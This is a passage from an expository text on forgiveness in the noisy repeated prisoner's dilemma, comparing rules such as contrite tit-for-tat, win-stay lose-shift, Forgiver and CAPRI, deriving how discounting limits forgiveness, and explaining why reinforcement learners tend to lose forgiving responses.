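The table compares the rules under the standard payoffs when both players use the same rule. The middle columns show how much payoff the pair loses from one slip and how much of that the player who did not slip loses. The last column shows how much a player gains by defecting once on purpose and then cooperating, compared with cooperating throughout.

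| Rule | Recovery time | Joint points lost | Lost by the injured player | Net gain from one deliberate defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-two-tats | 1 round | 1 | 3 | +2 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2 rounds | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2 rounds | 5 | 5 | 0, if the offender defects again in the next round |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 1/3 | 3 rounds on average | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The entry for win-stay, lose-shift holds only if the offender defects a second time. The offender then earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in the second, the same total as two rounds of mutual cooperation. Without the second defection, the offender is one point behind after two rounds and loses 3 more in every round that follows.

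Contrition and win-stay, lose-shift recover equally fast, but win-stay, lose-shift loses more because its recovery includes a round of mutual defection. That round lowers the pair's joint payoff by 4 points, while a one-sided defection lowers it by only 1. The joint loss from an accident can also be used to estimate average payoffs under steady noise. If each player slips in 1% of rounds, the pair has about one accident every fifty rounds, so each player's average falls by about a hundredth of the joint loss. The estimated averages are 2.99 points a round for tit-for-two-tats, 2.98 for contrite tit-for-tat, 2.97 for generous tit-for-tat and 2.95 for win-stay, lose-shift. All four are far above tit-for-tat's 2.25.

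When each rule plays copies of itself, the scores differ by a few hundredths of a point. The last column matters more. Contrite tit-for-tat is the only one of the four rules under which a deliberate offender loses points whatever it does next, and it also recovers faster than generosity does at its limit. A reactive policy had to trade punishing defection against recovering quickly. The standing record removes this trade-off by letting the offender cooperate while the injured player still punishes it.

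### Where each rule fails

Contrition depends on both players agreeing about who is in bad standing. They still agree after an implementation error, but a perception error can make them disagree. If B misreads A's cooperation in round 3 as a defection, the two alternate defections as tit-for-tat players would, because each believes the other's defections are unprovoked.

Contrition has no effect if players sometimes misread moves but always make the move they intend. Such a player never loses good standing in her own eyes, so she never has a punishment to accept. She defects exactly when she saw a defection in the last round, which is tit-for-tat. If misreadings are equally likely in both directions, the long-run average is 2.25 points a round, the same as for tit-for-tat.

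A second misreading at the wrong moment can leave each player convinced that the other is in bad standing. Both then defect, and each takes the other's defection as a refusal to make amends. Herrera, in *Don't Look Back in Anger*, describes this deadlock between two sides with conflicting narratives of the past, each waiting for the other to apologise. Herrera argues that a player can escape only by being willing to restore cooperation even when convinced that the other side began the conflict and has not apologised.

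A player using win-stay, lose-shift has that willingness automatically, because the rule doesn't depend on who was at fault. After the same misreading, B defects in round 4, both defect in round 5, and both cooperate in round 6. For the same reason, the rule does badly against a constant defector. The player earns 0 after cooperating, switches to defection, earns 1, switches back and earns 0 again. She averages 0.5 points a round, while the defector averages (5 + 1)/2 = 3, the same as each player earns from mutual cooperation.

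That tie is a coincidence of the standard payoffs. Constant defection does worse than cooperation against this rule only if 2R > T + P, which in the donation game means b > 2c. At equality, noise would let a lone constant defector outscore a population of win-stay, lose-shift players. With a 1% error rate, the defector earns 2.985 points a round against them, while they each earn 2.951 with each other.

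Tit-for-two-tats fails against the alternator, who earns 4 points a round and leaves the tolerant player with 1.5. An opponent doesn't have to be looking for the weakness to benefit from it. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* gives a four-round loop that the rule can fall into against win-stay, lose-shift:

| Tit-for-two-tats | C | C | D | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
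| Win-stay, lose-shift | D | D | D | C |

A single slip by either player is enough to start this loop. The win-stay, lose-shift player defects, scores well, and keeps defecting until the tolerant player has seen two defections in a row and defects in response. The win-stay, lose-shift player then cooperates once, after which the tolerant player returns to cooperating and the loop begins again. Over the loop, the tolerant player averages 1.5 points a round and the win-stay, lose-shift player 2.75.

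### The noisy tournament

These pairings suggest that a rule's value depends heavily on who else is playing. Wu and Axelrod tested this by adding noise to games among the programs from Axelrod's second tournament. They entered generous tit-for-tat, contrite tit-for-tat, Pavlov (another name for win-stay lose-shift) and a generous version of Pavlov. They also used theoretical analysis and an ecological simulation, in which each strategy's share of the population grows or shrinks with its score and no new strategies appear.

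Generous and contrite tit-for-tat both did well, but neither version of Pavlov did. Generosity worked better when the other players had not adapted to noise, and contrition worked better when they had.

Matches against plain tit-for-tat, which doesn't adjust for noise, show why. If the contrite player slips, she cooperates through the retaliation, the tit-for-tat player copies her cooperation, and the pair recovers in two rounds. If the tit-for-tat player slips, the contrite player's retaliation is justified, but her partner defects in return regardless. That justifies another retaliation, and the two take turns defecting until the next error. Contrition therefore repairs only the contrite player's own mistakes. Generosity repairs mistakes from either side, so it helps more when most partners can't repair their own. When partners also make amends, contrition corrects every slip in two rounds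 without leaving defections unpunished.

Pavlov does even worse against tit-for-tat. After a slip by either player, the pair enters a three-round loop in which the Pavlov player defects alone, both defect, and then the tit-for-tat player defects alone. Each averages 2 points a round, less than the 2.5 that two tit-for-tat players earn when they alternate defections. Pavlov's second defection would restore cooperation with another Pavlov player, but a tit-for-tat player responds to it by defecting again.

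The finding applies to a field of programs written in 1980 for a game without mistakes. According to *A new preprint* (2025), the best program from that field came only 16th in a far larger tournament of every available strategy, behind strategies that were almost all trained by reinforcement learning. The preprint still recommends generosity in noisy settings.

### Forgiver and the difference that taking turns makes

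In all of these matches, the players move at the same time. If they take turns, retaliation directly follows the offence, and one round of memory can do more. Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013) studied an alternating donation game in *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*.

They considered all 26 rules that a deterministic machine with one or two internal states can carry out. A player cooperates when in state C and defects when in state D, and the partner's latest move determines the next state. Tit-for-tat, grim trigger and Forgiver all start in state C, stay there while the partner cooperates, and move to state D when the partner defects. The three differ in when a player leaves state D. A tit-for-tat player leaves it when the partner cooperates, and a grim trigger player never does. A Forgiver player leaves it after one defection, whatever the partner has done.

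Zagorsky and colleagues assumed that players do not notice their own mistakes, so a player who defects by accident stays in state C. The first two rows of the table show what happens after A's accidental defection under this assumption, with A and B moving in turn.

| Turn | 1 (A) | 2 (B) | 3 (A) | 4 (B) | 5 (A) | 6 (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | D (slip) | D | D | D | D | D |
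| Forgiver, two states | D (slip) | D | D | C | C | C |
| Forgiver, memory-one | D (slip) | D | C | C | C | C |

Under two-state Forgiver, A mistakes B's retaliation for an attack and defects in response. Each player has then defected once in state D and returns to cooperation. This takes three rounds of two moves each, counting the round with the slip, which matches the figure Zagorsky and colleagues give.

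In the main case, b was 3, c was 1, players erred 5% of the time, and a game lasted 100 rounds. Two Forgiver players earned 174.8 points each, compared with 200 each for unbroken cooperation. Two tit-for-tat players earned 104.5 each and two win-stay, lose-shift players earned 106.5 each, because neither rule corrects errors when players alternate. A constant defector earned 148.4 against Forgiver, less than Forgiver players earned with each other.

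Zagorsky and colleagues then let higher-scoring rules spread from 10,000 random starting mixtures. In 77% of cases, the population settled on a cooperative mixture in which 82.6% used Forgiver. Grim trigger took over in 18% and constant defection in 5%. The cooperative outcome's share fell to 33% at b = 2 and rose to 93% at b = 5.

The benefit has to be high because a constant defector gets Forgiver to cooperate every other round. With very few errors the defector averages b/2, compared with b − c for two Forgiver players, so b must exceed 2c. This is the same limit as for win-stay, lose-shift in the simultaneous game. With an error rate of ε, Zagorsky and colleagues derive the condition

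b/c > (2 + ε − ε²)/(1 − 2ε),

which is about 2.28 at a 5% error rate.

Forgiver's success also depends on which other strategies are present. Tit-for-tat and some near-unconditional cooperators can invade a population of Forgiver players and then coexist with them. None of the 26 rules was random, so Forgiver never competed with generous tit-for-tat. Zagorsky and colleagues attribute part of the mixture's stability to this restricted set of rules.

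The memory-one policy (1, 0, 1, 1) is closely related to Forgiver and cooperates except after being exploited. The only difference is that a memory-one player sees her own actual last move, including mistakes. This helps in the alternating game (last row of the table). On turn 3, A sees that she defected and then B did, so she cooperates. The pair therefore defects one time fewer than two Forgivers would.

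With simultaneous moves, the same policy cannot repair a slip:

| Round | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | D (slip) | C | D | C |
| B | C | D | C | D |

In round 4, B defects because A exploited it in round 3, and A cooperates because it exploited B. In round 5 the roles are reversed, because A now sees only that A cooperated and B defected. The players alternate forever, as two tit-for-tat players do. Two-state Forgiver produces the same sequence. The policy can still recover from mutual defection at once, so with rare errors the pair spends about half its time cooperating and half alternating. It averages about 2.75 points a round, which is better than tit-for-tat's 2.25 but well below the four rules compared earlier.

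A result from the alternating game therefore doesn't carry over to the simultaneous game, even for a rule with the same name and nearly the same definition. Win-stay, lose-shift shows the reverse pattern because it corrects errors only when the players move simultaneously.

### What two or three rounds of memory buy

Contrite tit-for-tat needs a record of each player's standing, which can depend on moves made any number of rounds ago. After a long run of mutual defection, the last few rounds look the same whichever player defected first, and only the record shows which player owes the other a cooperative move. A natural alternative is to remember only a fixed number of recent rounds.

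*Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, by Yi, Baek and Choi, looked for the shortest memory that suffices. Instead of running a tournament, they wrote down three requirements and searched for deterministic rules that met all of them:

- Efficiency: two players who use the rule cooperate almost all the time as errors become rare.
- Defensibility: no partner, whatever rule they use, can repeatedly earn more than the player does.
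- Distinguishability: the player earns more than an unconditional cooperator does when the two meet. This blocks the drift towards unconditional cooperation that lets defectors in.

No deterministic memory-one rule meets even the first two. To be safe from a constant defector, a player must defect after being exploited and after mutual defection. To keep cooperation going, she must cooperate after mutual cooperation. Her only remaining choice is what to do after exploiting her partner. Cooperating then gives tit-for-tat and defecting gives grim trigger, and neither rule sustains cooperation with a copy of itself when players make mistakes.

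With two rounds of memory there are 65,536 deterministic rules. Four meet all three requirements, and they differ only in how they respond when both players slip at once. Yi and colleagues chose the one that also recovers from those double slips and called it TFT-ATFT. A player normally uses tit-for-tat. After her own mistake she switches to anti-tit-for-tat, doing the opposite of her partner's last move. She goes back to tit-for-tat once mutual cooperation returns, or once her partner has defected alone twice in a row. The strategy needs at least two rounds of memory because a player can recognise her last move as a mistake only by comparing it with the move her rule prescribed after the round before.

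| Round | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | D (slip) | D | C | C |
| B | C | D | D | C |

Recovery takes three rounds, and the pair loses 6 points, more than with any of the four rules compared earlier. A player who defects on purpose and then cooperates loses 1 point, the same as against contrite tit-for-tat.

The players go through mutual defection in round 4 because, with only two rounds of memory, the offender cannot safely do what a contrite player does. Suppose a rule required Alice to cooperate after any exchange of one defection each. Bob could defect, cooperate while Alice punished him, and then defect again. Alice's last two rounds would now contain her own defection followed by his, exactly as if he were punishing her for a slip, so she would cooperate. If Bob then cooperated for one round and repeated the cycle, he would earn 13 points every four rounds and Alice 8.

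A third round of memory closes the gap because it includes Bob's first defection. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, used a supercomputer to search all of the roughly 1.84 × 10¹⁹ deterministic rules with three rounds of memory. They call a rule a friendly rival if it is both efficient and defensible. Eight rules with two rounds of memory qualify. With three rounds, about 7 trillion do, though that is still only about one in 2.6 million.

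Among the strategies that also meet the third requirement, the most common recovery from a single slip is also the shortest. It takes two rounds and follows the same moves as contrite tit-for-tat. Murase and Baek point out that a defensible strategy cannot recover faster, because the injured player must defect at least once to avoid being exploited. Tit-for-two-tats recovers in one round only by giving up this protection against exploitation.

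From the rules with this recovery, they picked out one that people could remember. They named it CAPRI after its five parts:

1. Cooperate after three rounds of mutual cooperation.
2. Accept punishment after defecting by mistake, and keep cooperating.
3. Punish a partner's defection from mutual cooperation by defecting once, then cooperate.
4. Recover cooperation if either player cooperates during mutual defection.
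5. In all other cases, defect.

It follows from the definition of a friendly rival that such a rule is a best response to itself. As errors become rare, two players using it each earn R. If one partner switches to another rule, the pair's average cannot exceed R, because no pattern of play gives the two a higher total than mutual cooperation. Defensibility means the partner who switched earns no more than the other player, and so gets at most R. A player can therefore announce the rule in advance without risk. Unlike the limit on q, this argument doesn't depend on the exact payoffs.

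Murase and Baek prove the second guarantee, that if everyone in a population uses a friendly rival, no mutant has a better chance of taking over than a mutant with no advantage. This holds for any population size and any strength of selection. A mutant can still take over by chance, but selection never favours it.

Simulations support this, though against limited competition. TFT-ATFT took over almost the whole population from 99.3% of 4,854 starting mixtures, but its only rivals were the 16 deterministic memory-one rules, and the benefit of cooperation was exactly twice the cost, a ratio at which win-stay, lose-shift just fails to deter constant defectors. Murase and Baek tested CAPRI against reactive strategies, including generous ones, and against TFT-ATFT. CAPRI was the most common single strategy across almost the whole range of benefits, population sizes and error rates they tried.

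Both guarantees concern long-run averages in a game without discounting. Recovery can be slow, because a second slip during it sends two CAPRI players into mutual defection under the fifth rule. They keep defecting until one of them cooperates by mistake, which takes about fifty rounds at a 1% error rate. Misreadings cause the same problem. If B misreads one of A's cooperative moves, two CAPRI players exchange a few defections and then settle into mutual defection until the next mistake. Two TFT-ATFT players alternate instead, also until the next mistake. Yi and colleagues therefore claim resilience to misreadings only when misreadings are much rarer than slips.

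The third requirement has a drawback that does not show up when CAPRI is tested against copies of itself. A CAPRI player who slips expects to be punished. If the partner lets it pass, the history no longer fits any of the first four rules, and the player defects. Against an unconditional cooperator she goes on defecting, which is the purpose of the requirement. Against a tit-for-two-tats player, who overlooks the slip, she defects until the partner has seen two defections in a row and retaliates, and the two end up in mutual defection. Most players in the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues used lenient strategies of this kind whenever the benefit was at least twice the cost. Murase and Baek leave the question of how well people could play CAPRI to future experiments.

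## How the time horizon limits forgiveness

A player who forgives loses points in the next round and regains them later, so the value of forgiving depends on how much later rounds count, which the discount factor δ measures. If players are impatient and the game may also stop, the two effects multiply. A player who values the next round at 0.8 of this one and expects it to take place with probability 0.8 has δ = 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The limits on generosity derived so far assume δ close to 1, and they tighten as δ falls.

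### Forgiving or retaliating against tit-for-tat

Suppose A defects by accident in round 3 but otherwise plays tit-for-tat. B cooperated in round 3, so A will cooperate in round 4. B can forgive, which restores mutual cooperation at once, or retaliate and continue with tit-for-tat, after which the two players take turns defecting. The table shows B's payoffs.

| Round | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
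| B forgives | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B retaliates | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Difference | −2 | +3 | −2 | +3 |

Compared with retaliating, forgiving is 2 points behind over one round and 1 point ahead over two. It is behind again over three rounds, even over five, and ahead over six or more. A comparison over three rounds therefore favors retaliation.

With a discount factor of δ, forgiving changes a player's payoff over each pair of rounds by −2 + 3δ, valued at the start of the pair, so it is worthwhile only if δ is at least 2/3. For other payoffs, the threshold is (T − R)/(R − S), which equals c/b in the donation game.

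A, the offender, has defected by accident, and B, who plays tit-for-tat, is about to retaliate. If A defects for good, A earns 1 in every round. If A accepts the retaliation and cooperates from then on, A earns 0 once and 3 in every later round. If A accepts it but then defects in return, as tit-for-tat prescribes, A earns 0, 5, 0, 5 and so on. The table gives the discounted totals from round 4 for both roles.

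| | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injured player defects for good | 5.25 | 6.00 | 14.00 |
| Injured player retaliates, then alternates | 5.21 | 6.67 | 26.32 |
| Injured player forgives | 3.75 | 6.00 | 30.00 |
| Offender defects for good | 1.25 | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| Offender alternates | 1.04 | 3.33 | 23.68 |
| Offender accepts the retaliation, then cooperates | 0.75 | 3.00 | 27.00 |

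For the offender, alternating beats permanent defection when 5δ/(1 − δ²) > 1/(1 − δ), or δ > 1/4. Cooperating after the retaliation beats alternating when 3δ/(1 − δ) > 5δ/(1 − δ²), or δ > 2/3. The injured player's choices change at the same two values because a tit-for-tat partner's next move depends only on the player's last move.

Between 1/4 and 2/3, an offender cooperates through the retaliation only so that it can exploit the partner once the partner cooperates again. The offender's first cooperative move looks exactly like repair, and the partner can tell whether it was only from the offender's next move.

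The same calculation applies to a player considering a deliberate defection, who faces the choice that B faced in round 4. Tit-for-tat therefore deters defection only if δ is at least 2/3. But its threat is weak, because when δ is above 2/3, an injured player facing a tit-for-tat partner does better by not retaliating. She would prefer to retaliate only when δ is below 2/3, which is too low for the threat to deter defection.

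Contrite tit-for-tat doesn't have this problem, because the offender doesn't retaliate and the injured player gains by punishing. It also requires δ of at least 2/3, because a player who defects deliberately gains 2 points immediately and loses 3 a round later.

### Generosity in a short game

In the donation game, a player whose partner uses (1, q) pays c to cooperate. Cooperating raises the probability that the partner cooperates in the next round from q to 1, and this is worth δb(1 − q) now. It has no further effect, because the partner forgets everything before the last round. Cooperating therefore pays only if δb(1 − q) is at least c, or

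q ≤ 1 − c/(δb).

At δ = 1 this is the undiscounted limit, which also follows from the theorem for games without discounting in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*. The table uses b = 3 and c = 1 and treats δ as the probability of another round. Its last two columns assume that both players forgive at the highest safe rate.

| δ | Average length of the game | Highest safe q | Mean recovery time | Chance of recovering before the game ends |
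|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | endless | 2/3 | 1.5 rounds | 100% |
| 0.9 | 10 rounds | 0.63 | 1.6 rounds | 85% |
| 0.75 | 4 rounds | 0.56 | 1.8 rounds | 63% |
| 0.5 | 2 rounds | 1/3 | 3 rounds | 25% |
| 0.4 | 1.7 rounds | 1/6 | 6 rounds | 10% |
| 1/3 | 1.5 rounds | 0 | never | 0% |

A short horizon forces players to forgive less often and leaves them fewer rounds in which to do it. The mean recovery time ignores the end of the game, so the last column is the better guide. It equals (δ − c/b)/(1 − c/b), which falls linearly from 1 to 0 as δ drops from 1 to c/b.

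When δ is below c/b, no strategy can sustain cooperation in this game, because even the threat of permanent defection after a single defection does not outweigh the immediate gain from defecting. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (2023) describes the donation game as turning into a repeated game as δ rises from zero. But with b = 3 and c = 1, repetition does not change what self-interested players can sustain until δ reaches 1/3.

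The horizon has to be longer under the standard payoffs. The exploiter to guard against still alternates between defection and cooperation. That player gains 2 points by defecting and loses 3 in the next round with probability 1 − q, so the limit on forgiveness is q ≤ 1 − 2/(3δ). At δ = 0.9 the limit is 0.26, which gives a mean recovery time of nearly four rounds. At δ = 0.75 it is 1/9, so recovery takes nine rounds on average in a game with a mean length of four. The limit falls to zero at δ = 2/3.

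Frequent mistakes lower the limit further. If moves go wrong with probability ε, deciding to cooperate raises the chance of actually cooperating by only 1 − 2ε. The partner's response weakens by the same factor again, so the donation-game limit becomes

q ≤ 1 − c/((1 − 2ε)δb).

This helps explain the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues, where δ was 7/8 and ε was 1/8. At a benefit-to-cost ratio of 1.5, a player facing tit-for-tat gets back only 0.98 points for each point she gives up, compared with 1.31 if there were no mistakes. No value of q therefore gives her a reason to cooperate, which agrees with constant defection being the only equilibrium in that treatment.

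At the ratios of 2, 2.5 and 4, the limits are 0.24, 0.39 and 0.62. The volunteers overlooked about two-thirds of first defections, which is above the limit for a reactive policy at all three ratios. Players who count defections lose less from such leniency, because they punish a second or third defection.

Some policies with one round of memory, called zero-determinant strategies, force a fixed linear relation between the two players' payoffs, whatever the partner does. The extortionate and compliant players studied by Hilbe and colleagues use such strategies. *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games* (2017) shows that generous and extortionate strategies of this kind exist only if δ is above the same threshold, so a short enough horizon rules out both.

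### How long a punishment has to last

Players can also punish a defection by defecting together for a fixed number of rounds and then returning to cooperation. An offender gains T − R = 2 points in the round of the defection and loses R − P = 2 in each of the n rounds of punishment. Forgiving after n rounds is safe, in the sense that it doesn't invite deliberate defection, if

δ + δ² + … + δⁿ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P) = 1.

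The last column of the table shows what the pair loses, without discounting, when an accident sets off the punishment.

| Rounds of mutual defection | Lowest δ that makes forgiveness safe | Joint points lost after one accident |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 13 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 17 |
| Permanent | 0.50 | no limit |

Two win-stay, lose-shift players punish a defection for only one round, so under the standard payoffs a deliberate defection is profitable if players discount the future at all. Two rounds of punishment are enough to deter moderately patient players. The required number of rounds grows without limit as the discount factor δ falls toward 0.5, and at 0.5 only permanent defection is a sufficient deterrent.

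The shorter players expect the game to be, the longer they must punish a defection. At δ = 0.62, recovery takes three rounds, counting from the accident, and about three-quarters of games end before it is complete. At δ = 0.54, with three rounds of punishment, more than nine in ten games end too early. These players rarely get to resume cooperation after an accident, even though their strategies allow it.

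Fixed punishments work at a lower δ than tit-for-tat or generosity, which both need 2/3. Against tit-for-tat, an offender can restore cooperation by being exploited once, which loses them 3 points. Under a fixed punishment of two rounds of mutual defection, the offender loses up to 4 points and can't shorten the punishment. The threat is also credible, because defecting is each player's best move while the other is defecting and the length is fixed.

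The drawback of punishing for two rounds is that a pair loses 9 points after an accidental defection, compared with 2 for a contrite pair. If δ is above 2/3 and both players can keep track of who is at fault, contrition deters defection just as reliably, with the smaller loss. If δ is between 1/2 and 2/3, contrition no longer deters defection, but two-round punishment still does.

Shorter punishments are enough in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, because a player gains only half as much by defecting as they lose in each round of punishment. One round is enough if δ is at least 0.5, and two rounds are enough if δ is at least 0.37. No length works if δ is below 1/3, which is also the minimum for generosity.

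### The evolutionary case for forgiveness, and its reach

These calculations show when forgiveness is safe, but not whether forgiving strategies outcompete unforgiving ones. Dal Bó and Pujals (2013) studied that question in *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, for players who are very patient and rarely make mistakes. In their model, a strategy spreads if it earns more than the average. Mistakes matter because they create situations that would otherwise never arise. Without mistakes, grim trigger and unconditional cooperation would earn the same when they met, so neither would have an advantage.

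A strategy's basin of attraction is the set of starting mixtures from which it takes over the population. Dal Bó and Pujals call a basin uniformly large if the strategy can always repel some fixed share of invaders, say 10%. The same share has to work against every finite set of rivals whenever δ is close enough to 1 and the error rate is close enough to 0.

With one resident strategy and one invader, the largest share of invaders that the residents can resist is

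1/(1 + (gain from matching the invader)/(loss from not matching the resident)).

The gain is how much more an invader earns than a resident when each plays an invader. The loss is how much more a resident earns than an invader when each plays a resident.

Dal Bó and Pujals show that grim trigger fails this test by using an invader that differs from it in only one situation. If both players defect in the first round, the invader starts over instead of defecting forever. This requires both players to slip at once, which is extremely rare, but the gain and the loss both arise only in that event, so its probability cancels out.

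After the double slip, two invaders cooperate from then on, while two grim players defect. An invader who meets a grim player loses 1 point by cooperating once against a defector, and then defects as well. If later mistakes are too rare to matter, then under the standard payoffs an invader who meets another invader gains (4δ − 2)/(1 − δ) more than a grim player would. Grim trigger can then resist invaders up to a share of (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1) of the population.

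| δ | Largest share of forgiving invaders that grim trigger resists |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.5% |
| 0.9 | 6% |
| 0.75 | 20% |
| 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.5 or less | any share |

As δ approaches 1, the long-run gain from renewed cooperation far exceeds the one-off loss from offering it, and almost any number of forgiving players can displace grim trigger. Dal Bó and Pujals extend the argument to show that no strategy has a uniformly large basin if there is some history after which it defects forever, whatever happens next. They also prove that a strategy that always prescribes the same move to both players can have a uniformly large basin only if, after every history, it returns to cooperating with itself almost all the time.

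Win-stay, lose-shift prescribes the same move to both players, and it passes the test if 2R > T + P. Proving this takes more than comparing the strategy with one rival at a time. Dal Bó and Pujals construct a case in which a strategy defeats each of two rivals separately but loses to a small mixture of both, because the rivals do very well against each other. They also show that checking the strategy against every pair of rivals is enough, even when the population contains many more.

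The standard payoffs just miss the condition, since 2R and T + P are both 6. Dal Bó and Pujals therefore propose a version that punishes for n rounds, and prove that it works if nR > T + (n − 1)P. With the standard payoffs, this first holds at n = 3. By the direct calculation above, two rounds are enough for patient players, but the proof requires a third because it counts n rounds of punishment as only n − 1.

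The positive result also requires mistakes to be very rare, with an error rate below a constant times (1 − δ)². At δ = 0.99, a game lasts 100 rounds on average and the error rate must be on the order of one in ten thousand, so most games contain no mistake. The earlier comparisons between rules used a steady 1% noise, which is far higher, so the theorem does not settle which rule does best under those conditions. The result against grim trigger doesn't depend on this link between the error rate and patience.

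When δ is close to 1, a punishment of a hundred rounds has almost no effect on the total payoff, so a strategy that punishes for that long can satisfy the theorem as easily as one that punishes for three. The theorem rules out only strategies that never forgive.

The theorem does not cover impatient players. At δ = 0.6, the forgiving variant can displace grim trigger only once half the population has adopted the variant, and at δ = 0.5 it cannot displace grim trigger at all. Dal Bó and Pujals themselves describe strategies that defect for long stretches and still have a sizeable basin at a given δ and error rate. Those basins shrink to nothing only as players become more patient and mistakes become rarer.

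Experiments with people partly support this. Dal Bó and Pujals cite work by Dal Bó and Fréchette in which cooperation was more frequent when grim trigger had a larger basin of attraction against constant defection. They also acknowledge that experiments have found little evidence of people using win-stay, lose-shift, and suggest testing whether it persists once most players have adopted it.

### When the last round is known

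A player who knows which round is last gives up 2 points by forgiving a cooperative partner in that round, with no later rounds in which to earn them back. What happens in earlier rounds depends on whether the partner anticipates the ending.

If the partner plays tit-for-tat to the end, a known ending gives a player reason to defect only in the final round. An injured player with two rounds left earns 3 + 5 = 8 points by forgiving now and defecting in the last round, but only 5 + 1 = 6 by defecting in both. With three rounds left, she earns 11 by forgiving and defecting at the end, and at most 10 by retaliating first. An offender who expects retaliation should also accept it, rather than defect again, whenever at least two rounds remain.

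If the partner also plans for the ending, cooperation unravels backwards from the last round, and the reward for forgiving disappears in every round, however long the game. Under the standard payoffs, a game with δ = 0.9 leaves room to forgive about a quarter of defections, while a game of exactly ten rounds leaves none, even though both last ten rounds on average.

The argument holds only if each player is confident that the other will follow it. Suppose two rounds remain and the partner will cooperate in the next one. The injured player believes that with probability x the partner is a true tit-for-tat player, and that otherwise the partner will defect in the last round regardless. Forgiving and then defecting earns 3 + 5x + (1 − x) = 4 + 4x on average, while defecting twice earns 6. She should forgive if x is at least one half. Forgiveness can therefore remain worthwhile until close to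 the end if she doubts her partner's foresight.

If players know when the game ends and an experimenter tests forgiveness by forcing a defection in the last round or two, a refusal to forgive may reflect only the approaching end. Ending the game at random avoids this problem, provided the chance of another round is high enough. Under the standard payoffs, a self-interested player facing tit-for-tat will retaliate whenever that chance is below 2/3, even if she would forgive in a longer game.

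## Why learning from reward tends to lose forgiveness

The limits derived so far apply to a player who can work out the best policy. Many artificial agents instead use reinforcement learning, in which an agent plays repeatedly, observes its payoffs and shifts its policy towards whatever earned more. Two agents that each learn from their own payoff often end up defecting against each other. Agents that do learn to cooperate may never learn a sensible response to a defection.

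### Three horizons that can differ

A short time horizon is one possible cause of lost forgiveness, but a learning problem has three separate horizons. The game's continuation probability is the chance of another round. The learner's discount factor is the weight its learning rule gives to later payoffs. The training program's episode length is the number of rounds it runs before starting a new game.

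The game's expected length, the training episode's length and the learner's discount horizon can differ, and any of them can be short while the others are long. Suppose a game is almost certain to continue, but the training program stops it three rounds after an accident. Over those three rounds, forgiving a tit-for-tat partner earns 1 point less than retaliating, and a discount factor of 0.99 hardly changes that. Short episodes do less harm if the program adds an estimate of what the remaining rounds would have been worth.

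The symbol δ can also stand for different horizons. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2024) compared people with learning algorithms at matching values of δ, which was the probability of another round for the people and the discount factor in the learning rule for the algorithms. The algorithms trained until neither had changed its policy for a billion rounds.

Short horizons cannot be the whole explanation. Forgiveness also collapses in Wolfe and Plotkin's model, where learners maximise their average payoff in endless games without discounting.

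### Cooperating pairs rarely practise forgiving

These learners know exactly how a small change in their policy would affect their payoff, and they move in the direction that raises it fastest. That direction comes from the gradient, which measures how quickly the payoff rises with each probability. In the donation game, suppose player 1 uses the reactive policy (p1, q1) and his partner cooperates in a share x2 of rounds. His gradients are

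gradient on p1 = x2 · (b·r2 − c)/(1 − r1·r2)

gradient on q1 = (1 − x2) · (b·r2 − c)/(1 − r1·r2),

where r1 and r2 are the two players' degrees of reciprocity, p − q.

Only the first factor differs, because player 1 uses p1 after his partner cooperates and q1 after she defects, and each probability matters in proportion to how often he uses it. The factor b·r2 − c is the net return on one extra cooperative move. Dividing by 1 − r1·r2 accounts for later rounds, in which the partner partly returns the extra cooperation, player 1 partly returns hers, and so on.

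Suppose both players have p = 0.999 and q = 0.3. Each defects in about one round in 300. For identical players, the gradient on q is (1 − p)/q times the gradient on p, which is 1/300 here. A learning step that changes p by 0.01 would therefore change q by only about 0.00003. The players mainly learn to answer cooperation with cooperation, which they already do almost every time.

A learner that has to estimate its gradients from actual play is worse off. Its partner defects about three times in 1,000 rounds, so the learner gets little evidence about how best to respond to a defection.

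### Weak reciprocators teach each other to defect

An agent learns forgiveness slowly when defections are rare, and it becomes less forgiving when its partner is only weakly reciprocal. If the partner's degree of reciprocity, p − q, is below c/b, both gradients are negative and the learner lowers its own p and q together. The sign of the gradients depends only on the partner, so even a highly reciprocal learner becomes less cooperative against such a partner. Unconditional cooperators and constant defectors both have p − q = 0, so an agent learns to defect against either.

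Most untrained agents are weak reciprocators. If p and q start at random values between 0 and 1 and c/b is 1/2, only one agent in eight has p − q above the threshold.

Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 agents starting from such random policies, with b = 1, c = 1/2, and both probabilities kept between 0.001 and 0.999. At each step, every agent played against the whole population, and then all agents updated their policies at once. Every agent in one population had a learning rate of 0.2, while learning rates in the other varied between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average.

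At the start, both gradients were negative for every possible policy. Forgiveness collapsed in both populations, with every agent's q falling to 0.001. The later outcome depended on how much reciprocity remained.

| | One learning rate | Varied learning rates |
|---|---|---|
| Forgiveness after the collapse | 0.001 for every agent | 0.001 for every agent |
| Reciprocity p after the collapse | higher average, lower maximum | lower average, higher maximum |
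| Eventual policy | always defect | close to generous tit-for-tat, q ≈ 0.5 |
| Payoff per round under that policy | 0.0005 | 0.499 |

The outcome depended on the slow learners. As the fast learners turned to defection, the slow learners had fewer occasions to respond to cooperation, so their reciprocity, p, hardly changed. Similarly, forgiveness, q, gets little training among cooperators because defection is rare. Against a population of constant defectors, q falls 999 times as fast as p. A slow learner that started with a high p could therefore lose its forgiveness late and keep its reciprocity.

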